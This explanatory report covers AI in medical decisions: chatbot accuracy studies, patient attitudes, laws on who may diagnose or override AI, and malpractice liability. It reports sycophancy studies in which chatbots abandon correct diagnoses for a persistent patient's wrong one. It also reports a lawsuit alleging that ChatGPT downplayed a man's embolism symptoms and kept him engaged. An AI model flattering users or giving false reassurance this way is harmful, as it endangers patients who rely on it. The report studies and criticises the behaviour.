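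The analysis did not adjust for age, health or anything else that might affect both answers. The AI use and the medical visit did not have to concern the same illness, and everyone in the survey had used AI, so there was no comparison group of non-users. Ding and Wang acknowledge most of these limits and describe their results as associations. To test for an effect, researchers could ask randomly chosen patients to consult a chatbot before an appointment, then compare their trust afterwards with other patients' trust.

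The survey also did not cover what happened when AI and physician disagreed. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, disagreement reduced trust in the doctor. The two studies are compatible if chatbots usually agree with doctors, since the average effect on trust could then be positive even though each disagreement reduces it.

### Wrong answers from capable models

How much weight a doctor should give a chatbot's opinion depends on how well the chatbot works for ordinary users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios that cast them as the patient. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control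 group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table shows how often the models named at least one relevant condition when given the full text and when talking to a participant.

| Model | Full scenario: relevant condition | Conversation: relevant condition | Full scenario: correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
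| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were about 1.8 times as high. Participants chose the correct action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

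In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message to the model left out important details, and only seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later. Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, Bean said that only one of the two had described the headache as the worst they had ever had. He said doctors are trained to ask about symptoms that patients may not think to mention.

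More information was lost when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were shorter, but only 38.7% of the conditions on them were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the models with users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also not ill and worked from written scenarios. A person with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

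All three models are now old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer ones on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5's advice on how urgently to seek care was correct or acceptable in 88.7% of responses, compared with 82.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 75.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, the figures were 84%, 72% and 62%. But the researchers entered the questions themselves, so these results are comparable to the first and last columns of the table and do not show what happens when patients choose what to type.

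*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises medical tests of chatbots because they usually start with a case that somebody has already put into words, and so skip the stage at which a patient does not yet know what matters. A better model could help at that stage by asking more questions, but only tests with people can show whether it does. Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with simulated ones. The simulated participants did much better, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

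Patients may also be unable to tell a good answer from a poor one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The groups were small, but the result fits with Bean and colleagues' finding that participants chose poorly between suggestions.

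### Is a chatbot an independent third reading?

A chatbot that knows only what the patient types will miss whatever the patient leaves out. It may also change its answer to suit the patient, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia who became convinced in 2025 that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. A chatbot supported this false belief and cited a study. His son contacted two doctors who had written the study, and they contradicted the chatbot, but Riley still refused treatment. By the time he relented it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

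The researchers gave nine models 1,391 written cases and asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses. A model playing the patient then insisted on its own diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their first choice in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the right one. Some models adopted diagnoses of diseases the researchers had invented, though Claude Sonnet 5 never did and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 2.8% of conversations.

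Even when the patient only expressed doubt and did not propose a diagnosis, the models changed their first choice in 65% of conversations on average.

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a chatbot's agreement should change the probability that a patient is right. Suppose the patient's theory starts with a 20% probability of being right, and the chatbot ends up agreeing 90% of the time when the patient is right. The figures in the first column of the table come from the study, and dividing 90% by each of them gives the likelihood ratio. The first three rows are for a plausible wrong diagnosis, and the last is for a patient who claims to have a rare disease that doctors have dismissed.

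| Chance of agreeing with a patient who is wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Probability that the patient is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 8.4 | 68% |
| 15.7% (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 5.7 | 59% |
| 32.1% (average of nine models) | 2.8 | 41% |
| 71.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 1.3 | 24% |

A chatbot's agreement is still useful evidence if it comes from the best model in the study, but it is almost worthless as evidence if it comes from the worst model and the patient was persistent. The calculation assumes that only the patient's theory influenced the chatbot. If the patient also left out a symptom that suggested a different diagnosis, even the first row is too optimistic.

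These conversations were simulated, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the cases contained more clinical detail than most patients would provide. Simulated patients predicted real people's results badly in Bean and colleagues' study, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real conversations.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) found models to be firmer. It challenged 14 models once each on questions from seven fields, including health and law. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies and dropped or replaced it in about 17%. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of replies, compared with 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Much of the difference from Manoranjan and colleagues' results may be because a single objection is easier to withstand than three, and because many of the questions had a definite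 factual answer.

The tone of a reply can also mislead. The models praised, apologised to or otherwise sided with the user in 85% of replies, including many in which they did not change their answer. A patient who reads an apology may think they have won the argument. When users challenged health advice, 57% of the replies referred them to an outside expert or source, often a doctor, so a patient who disagrees with a physician may be sent back to one.

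A chatbot's answer is closest to an independent reading if the patient describes all the symptoms and asks for possible causes before mentioning a theory. For the same reason, it helps for a physician to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A doctor whose patient brings in a chatbot's opinion can ask to see the conversation, since the first answer is usually better evidence than one given after an argument. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard who studies AI, told KIOS that just before or after an appointment is a good time to use a chatbot, but he discourages people from using one to decide whether something is an emergency.

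### Who patients think should decide

Two recent studies asked patients about AI used by a hospital or clinic, rather than AI the patients use themselves. *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 34 people in Germany, held between November 2022 and June 2023. Participants imagined that an AI-assisted brain scan suggested a serious disease such as multiple sclerosis, but that their physician doubted the result. Most wanted a third opinion, nearly always involving another physician. A minority would have trusted their physician without reservation, and only one participant would have trusted the AI and accepted treatment.

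Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement would give these patients what they asked for. They also wanted the physician to diagnose them independently, because they feared that doctors would approve whatever the AI suggested. Still, all but three participants would have chosen a radiology practice that used AI, provided that physicians remained responsible for the final diagnosis.

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 patients at a Belgian hospital and interviewed 16 of them, along with 11 physicians. About 63% of the surveyed patients agreed that AI could diagnose accurately, but only 45% wanted it used in their own care, and another 45% were unsure. In the interviews, patients consistently wanted a physician responsible for the decision. They were more willing to forgive a physician's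 mistake than an AI system's, apparently because a physician can explain what happened and answer for it.

The physicians accepted this responsibility but pointed out that they do not control how the software works. One radiologist complained that if doctors still had to check everything and take the blame, the software was not worth its price. Another said the software "will never say that it doesn't know", which is a drawback in the uncertain cases where a second reading would help most.

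In both studies, patients wanted a physician to make the final diagnosis, but for somewhat different reasons. The German participants emphasised the physician's ability to see the whole person and catch the AI's errors. The Belgian patients cared more about having someone to hold responsible. Only the first reason would weaken if AI became much better at taking a patient's circumstances into account. Both studies are small, and Karger's participants were unusually well educated and comfortable with technology. Neither covered what should happen if the patient's own symptoms contradicted both the physician and the AI.

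The studies differ more on whether doctors should tell patients that they have used AI. Karger's participants considered this a basic requirement. Some of the Belgian patients agreed, but one compared the physician to a plumber, whose tools don't interest the customer. Some physicians in Koshmanova and colleagues' study thought that telling patients respected their autonomy, while others feared that it would confuse patients or make them anxious, especially if the AI had flagged something the physician considered harmless.

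A consultation can involve two AI systems that nobody mentions, one that the patient consulted at home and one that the physician used to read the scan. If both suggest the same diagnosis, patient and physician may each feel that the other has confirmed it. Each could ask whether the other used AI and what it suggested, which would take less than a minute.

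## Laws and professional rules on who decides

The German and Belgian patients who wanted a physician to make the final diagnosis already have something close to that in law. But the physician does not have the final say on treatment, because a competent adult can refuse it. The law also lets some software act without anyone's approval.

### Making the diagnosis

Most countries allow only licensed professionals to practise medicine, which US states usually define to include diagnosing disease. Patients can disagree with a physician about their own condition, but they cannot make the physician record their belief as a diagnosis or prescribe a drug because of it. An AI monitor has no licence, and in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, Zhang (2026) argues that the law should not recognise medical AI as a legal subject, which can hold rights and duties, so a person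 or organisation must be responsible for its output.

Physicians who have the power to diagnose also have a duty to do it carefully. In China, as Zhang explains, courts judge diagnosis and treatment by what a reasonable physician would have done in the same circumstances. English and American courts use broadly similar tests. A diagnosis can therefore be wrong without being negligent. For example, a physician who responds to a watch alert with a proper examination and a suitable recording may have met the standard even if the patient's heart starts fibrillating again the next day. If a patient faints and the physician dismisses them because a wearable recorded nothing, the physician might not have met it.

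### Accepting or refusing treatment

The English case of Ms B, decided in 2002, shows that the right to refuse treatment extends to life support. A bleed in her spinal cord had paralysed her from the neck down, and a ventilator was keeping her alive. She asked her doctors to switch it off. They were unwilling, and there had been doubts about her mental capacity to make the decision. The High Court found that she had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Another hospital switched off the ventilator, and she died.

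Ms B's right to refuse treatment did not depend on whether she was correct about her prognosis or whether her choice was wise, so even a perfectly accurate AI prediction of her survival would have made no difference. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Disagreeing with a doctor or a monitor does not prove that someone lacks capacity. The right to refuse has exceptions, such as laws that allow compulsory treatment for some mental disorders.

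A patient's right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it. Leslie Burke, who had a degenerative brain condition, asked the English courts to guarantee that doctors would not withdraw artificial feeding when he could no longer speak. In 2005, the Court of Appeal held that a patient cannot oblige a doctor to give treatment the doctor considers clinically inappropriate, although the doctor should offer to arrange a second opinion. The court added that withdrawing food from a competent patient who wanted to live would be a crime.

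It makes sense to distinguish refusals from demands because treating Ms B against her will interfered with her body, whereas declining to prescribe a drug does not interfere with the patient's body. A demand also requires a doctor to act against their professional judgement, often using resources that other patients need. So a man whose watch indicates atrial fibrillation can refuse a blood thinner that his cardiologist recommends, but he cannot insist on one that the cardiologist thinks would harm him.

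### What the physician has to disclose

Patients need to know their options to make a meaningful choice about treatment. Zhang notes that disclosure, unlike the quality of treatment, is judged from the patient's side, by whether the physician gave the patient the information that mattered to the decision. In one Chinese case, a patient's eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a fatty lump in 1999. The operation was appropriate and competently done, but the hospital had not clearly warned the patient that it could damage the muscle that lifts the eyelid. The court held that the hospital had wronged the patient by taking away the chance to decide.

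Zhang recommends the test from the 1992 Australian case Rogers v Whitaker, under which a physician should disclose a risk if a reasonable patient would consider it significant, or if the physician knows or should know that this particular patient would. It is unclear whether either part of the test requires a physician to reveal that an AI system disagreed. A reasonable patient might well want to know that the system suggested a recognised treatment the physician had rejected, but probably not that it made an obvious error because a sensor had slipped. A patient who asks directly whether the software agreed has a much stronger claim to be told.

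In McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor need only discuss reasonable treatments, and that professional judgement determines which treatments are reasonable. Dr. Parker, the physician in the invented embolism case, would have to mention the full dose of anticoagulant because it is the standard treatment. She might not have to mention a dose that only PE-TER supported.

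Consent also becomes harder when the patient cannot speak. Chinese rules from 1994 required a relative's signature as well as the patient's consent for surgery. In 2007, according to Zhang, a pregnant woman and her fetus died after her husband refused to sign. The rules now allow immediate treatment in an emergency if staff cannot obtain the opinion of the patient or close relatives and a responsible person at the hospital approves. English law lets doctors treat a patient who lacks capacity if the treatment is in the patient's best interests, and relatives cannot normally veto it unless the patient has given them legal authority. Neither system lets a monitor make the decision, even when only the monitor is still collecting information about the patient's condition.

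### The power to override in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal rule on overriding AI. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system safely. They must also be able "to otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation.

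Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers an AI medical device if European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. That includes most software that doctors use for diagnosis and most software that monitors vital signs. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. A watch that estimates fitness and makes no medical claim would normally fall outside these rules.

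The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply to separately listed systems, including those for emergency triage, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a law firm's guide, confirms that the later date covers most AI medical devices.

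Even then, many monitors will be exempt. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private hospital could still buy a monitor in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14.

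Lawmakers have also disputed whether the Act should apply to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting them from its high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the EU's member states and Parliament rejected the proposal in May 2026. However, the July regulation lets the Commission limit particular requirements, including Article 14, if device law protects patients at least as well.

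The argument has continued in a separate reform of device law. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both sets of rules, while keeping rules on human oversight of high-risk devices in health institutions. The committee's position, reported in Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, is not yet law.

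Article 14 would settle fewer disputes than its wording suggests. It requires that an overseer be able to override the system. The hospital chooses the overseer, who must have the necessary competence, training and authority but need not be a physician. Adam Hart, who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, would have gained no power from Article 14 if the hospital had chosen the charge nurse as overseer. The article also sets no rule for when to override the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It doesn't require this for a diagnosis, although Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement would work in a similar way.

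The duty concerning automation bias is weaker still. The Act requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this is hard to enforce and does not adequately address the bias's causes in a system's design and surroundings. A company could comply by putting a warning in the manual, but even the Pakistani physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI seemed to be misled by its errors. The Act's general duty on training has also been looser since July 2026. Organisations that use AI must support their staff's understanding of it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

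### What professional bodies recommend

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) makes protecting human autonomy its first principle and concludes that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. It also calls for valid patient consent. The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, endorsed a "physician-in-the-loop" principle when it revised its AI policy in October 2025. The association's older Declaration of Lisbon recognises a competent adult's right to accept or refuse any test or treatment.

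The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it thinks the technology should assist physicians. At its annual meeting in June 2026, delegates adopted new policies meant to keep AI from replacing physicians' judgement, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The AMA reports that the policies oppose insurers using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physician review.

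Courts and licensing boards may treat these positions as evidence of good practice, although the positions are not laws. Two of the three organisations represent physicians, who have an interest in remaining the ones who decide. Their recommendation of "physician oversight" may be right, but it is less neutral than the same recommendation from a patients' group would be. All three organisations also concentrate on who should be in control, and give less guidance to a physician who is in control but doesn't know whether to believe the AI.

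US state medical and nursing boards also give limited guidance on what to do when an AI recommendation conflicts with clinical judgement, according to *Closing the Solidarity Gap Requires Closing the Accountability Gap for Patient-Facing AI* (Galatzan, Dudding and Johnson, 2026).

### Devices, decision support and wellness products

In the United States, the rules for a monitor depend mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The FDA reviews medical devices, including software intended to diagnose or treat disease. FDA clearance covers what a company may sell and for which purposes, but it does not require a physician to believe the output or a patient to act on it.

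Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, rather than a patient.
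- It lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

An AI monitor that reads a continuous heart signal fails the first condition, and an app that advises patients directly fails the third. Under the fourth condition, which makes part of the philosophers' dispute about black boxes a legal matter, a system whose reasoning a physician can check may escape FDA review, but one that a physician has to take on trust should go through it. This is sensible if outside testing makes an unexplained output trustworthy, as Durán and Jongsma argue. But a physician who could check the reasoning may not have time. In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device.

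Under its guidance on wellness products, also revised in January 2026, the FDA does not intend to apply device rules to low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle. These can include wearables that estimate bodily measurements without puncturing the skin, provided that the maker doesn't present the results as a diagnosis or a guide to treatment. Apple needed clearance for its alerts because they notify people that they may have hypertension. A company could use a similar optical sensor for a general fitness score without clearance.

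The same watch can show both a cleared feature and a wellness score. The category matters to a physician whose patient brings in a reading, because a cleared feature has published accuracy figures, from which the physician can calculate a likelihood ratio, while a wellness score may have none.

### When software may act alone

Some devices act before anyone could approve what they do. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, and automated insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes. People decide beforehand, when a physician chooses the settings and the patient agrees to the device. A conscious patient who feels well cannot stop a mistaken shock as it happens, but can later ask a doctor to turn the shocks off. This arrangement works because a delay could be fatal and because someone has agreed in advance to a narrow set of actions.

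In 2018, the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician's interpretation. Patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist, so a person still decides on treatment.

A pilot in Utah goes further by letting software renew prescriptions. The state can temporarily waive some of its rules for companies testing AI, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement with one of them, Doctronic. The software asks patients about their condition and can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances such as opioids. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software began to act alone, and it is supposed to pass doubtful cases to a physician.

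Renewing a prescription is a relatively safe place to start, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. But the patient's kidney function may have worsened since then, and the software can detect that only if it appears in the records or the patient reports the right symptoms. Rare errors might also not appear in the first 250 renewals. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be about 61%. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded to the pilot with a newspaper article calling for rigorous evaluation before such systems enter patient care.

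California has moved in the opposite direction for insurance. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may still use AI, but the software must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances and cannot rely solely on group data. The law adopts Funer and Pozzi's objection to applying group statistics to individuals. Because it governs payment, it does not stop a hospital from following an alert. But if a patient cannot afford a treatment without insurance, the insurer's decision may determine whether they receive it.

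### Liability for following or overriding AI

A patient who sues a physician for negligence generally has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm, which is a separate question from whether the AI was right. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this would mean for physicians in the United States.

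| AI recommends | Is it right for this patient? | Physician follows it | Physician overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Good outcome | Harm, liability likely |
| Standard care | No | Harm, but no liability | Good outcome |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Good outcome | Harm, but no liability |
| Non-standard care | No | Harm, liability likely | Good outcome |

In the table, a physician who gives standard care is safe from liability even when the AI correctly advised something better. The law therefore encourages physicians to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the value of a system that can detect what they miss. This could change if following a particular system became standard care, because physicians would then need to justify overriding it.

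Jurors may also not follow the reasoning in the table. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, others that an AI system had also found nothing, and others that an AI system had flagged the abnormality but the radiologist had disagreed. The table below shows how many sided with the patient who was suing.

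| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When an AI system had detected the abnormality the radiologist missed, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, that share did not clearly fall. Other participants also learned how often the system was wrong. In the brain bleed case, those who learned about its false alarms were considerably less likely to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with it.

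It is rational for jurors to consider the AI's finding. A warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again, and a radiologist who ignores it has been less careful than one who never received it. How much less careful depends on how often the warnings are false, so the error rate should matter to jurors.

The incentive follows from the threshold formula. If the benefit of a follow-up scan is four times its harm, the threshold for ordering one is 20%. If fear of a lawsuit makes the radiologist treat a missed case as twice as bad, the benefit counts as eight times the harm and the threshold falls to 11%. Patients whose probability of having the condition is between 11% and 20% would then get a scan that is expected to do them more harm than good. Patients' reactions also encourage testing, since participants in the study by Madanay and colleagues rated a radiologist lower for advising less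 testing than the AI did.

In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 US adults read about a patient harmed by a drug treatment and judged whether the physician had acted reasonably. Some of the physicians described had followed an AI system's advice. Participants judged a physician who accepted the system's advice to give standard care more reasonable than one who rejected it. When the system advised non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave no comparable protection, contrary to what the first table would suggest. Both experiments therefore give physicians some reason to agree with AI.

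Participants in such experiments decide alone after reading a short account, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but the fear of being sued still affects physicians' decisions. A hospital could reduce this pressure by recording the system's false alarm rate and the physician's reasons at the time of each disagreement, so that both would be available in court.

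Patients may also sue the hospital that chose or maintained a system, or the company that made it. Galatzan and colleagues argue that accountability in the United States still relies mainly on clinicians' licences. Liability remains largely individual, even though organisations increasingly decide to adopt AI and clinicians may have little practical ability to opt out. Europe is shifting some liability to manufacturers. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product will not have to prove that the maker was negligent, and courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

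### A lawsuit over a chatbot's reassurance

When no clinician is involved, the patient has only the company to sue. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, he alleges that he spent months asking ChatGPT about worsening symptoms and that it played down the danger. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it allegedly called this "not something dangerous". It also allegedly used his faith to keep him engaged and told him to stay in his recliner. On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He survived, and says doctors told him his immobility had probably made it worse.

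Yarza Navarro-Schär adds in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* that, according to the suit, the chatbot reinforced the man's decision to stay at home even when people around him urged him to go to the hospital. If so, the people who could see him were right, but he preferred the advice of a system that had only his typed messages.

Winters accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence and of practising medicine without authorisation. FindLaw reports that he also claims the product was defectively designed. He wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors consider it safe. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never substitute for medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). The company also argues that blaming chatbots alone oversimplifies how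 people make medical decisions.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Winters would have to show that OpenAI either owed him a duty of care or sold a defective product, and that he would have sought help sooner without the chatbot's advice. The warnings from people around him could help OpenAI by showing that he had other advice, or help Winters by showing that the chatbot was persuasive enough to outweigh it. A court would also have to weigh OpenAI's disclaimer against its invitation to users to upload their health records.

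GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT that Winters used, has been retired, but safety concerns have continued with the newer ChatGPT Health. Galatzan and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of non-urgent cases. In a separate pending case covered by CBS News, a family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a doctor when it advised a young man about drugs before he died of an overdose.

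### How a patient can contest a decision

Patients who disagree with a physician, a monitor or both can usually get another physician's opinion, though not always as a legal right. The Declaration of Lisbon says patients may ask for one at any stage. Patients in England have no legal right to a second opinion from the National Health Service, but doctors rarely refuse to arrange one. Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65, helps pay for a second opinion before non-emergency surgery, and for a third if the first two differ. Martha's Rule offers a faster route for patients who are getting worse in an English hospital. Patients should ask whether the new physician will rely on the same AI output.

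Correcting a record is harder. US privacy law lets patients ask a hospital or doctor to amend their health records, and normally requires an answer within 60 days. The provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Both rights work well for a wrong date or another patient's test result, but less well for a diagnosis, which may accurately record what a physician concluded. They would have helped Kathryn only partly, because correcting a hospital's notes would not have changed an opioid score that a company calculated from prescription records, all of which may have been accurate.

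The right to an explanation is more limited. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask an organisation to explain the part AI played in a decision that significantly affects them, but only if the system is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. That would include emergency triage software, but not a monitor that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient could therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of why a bedside monitor classed them as low-risk.

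The GDPR may fill part of the gap. It restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies heavily on it. If courts applied that reasoning to medicine, a patient could demand an explanation of a risk score that physicians routinely follow, even if the hospital argued that a physician had made the decision.
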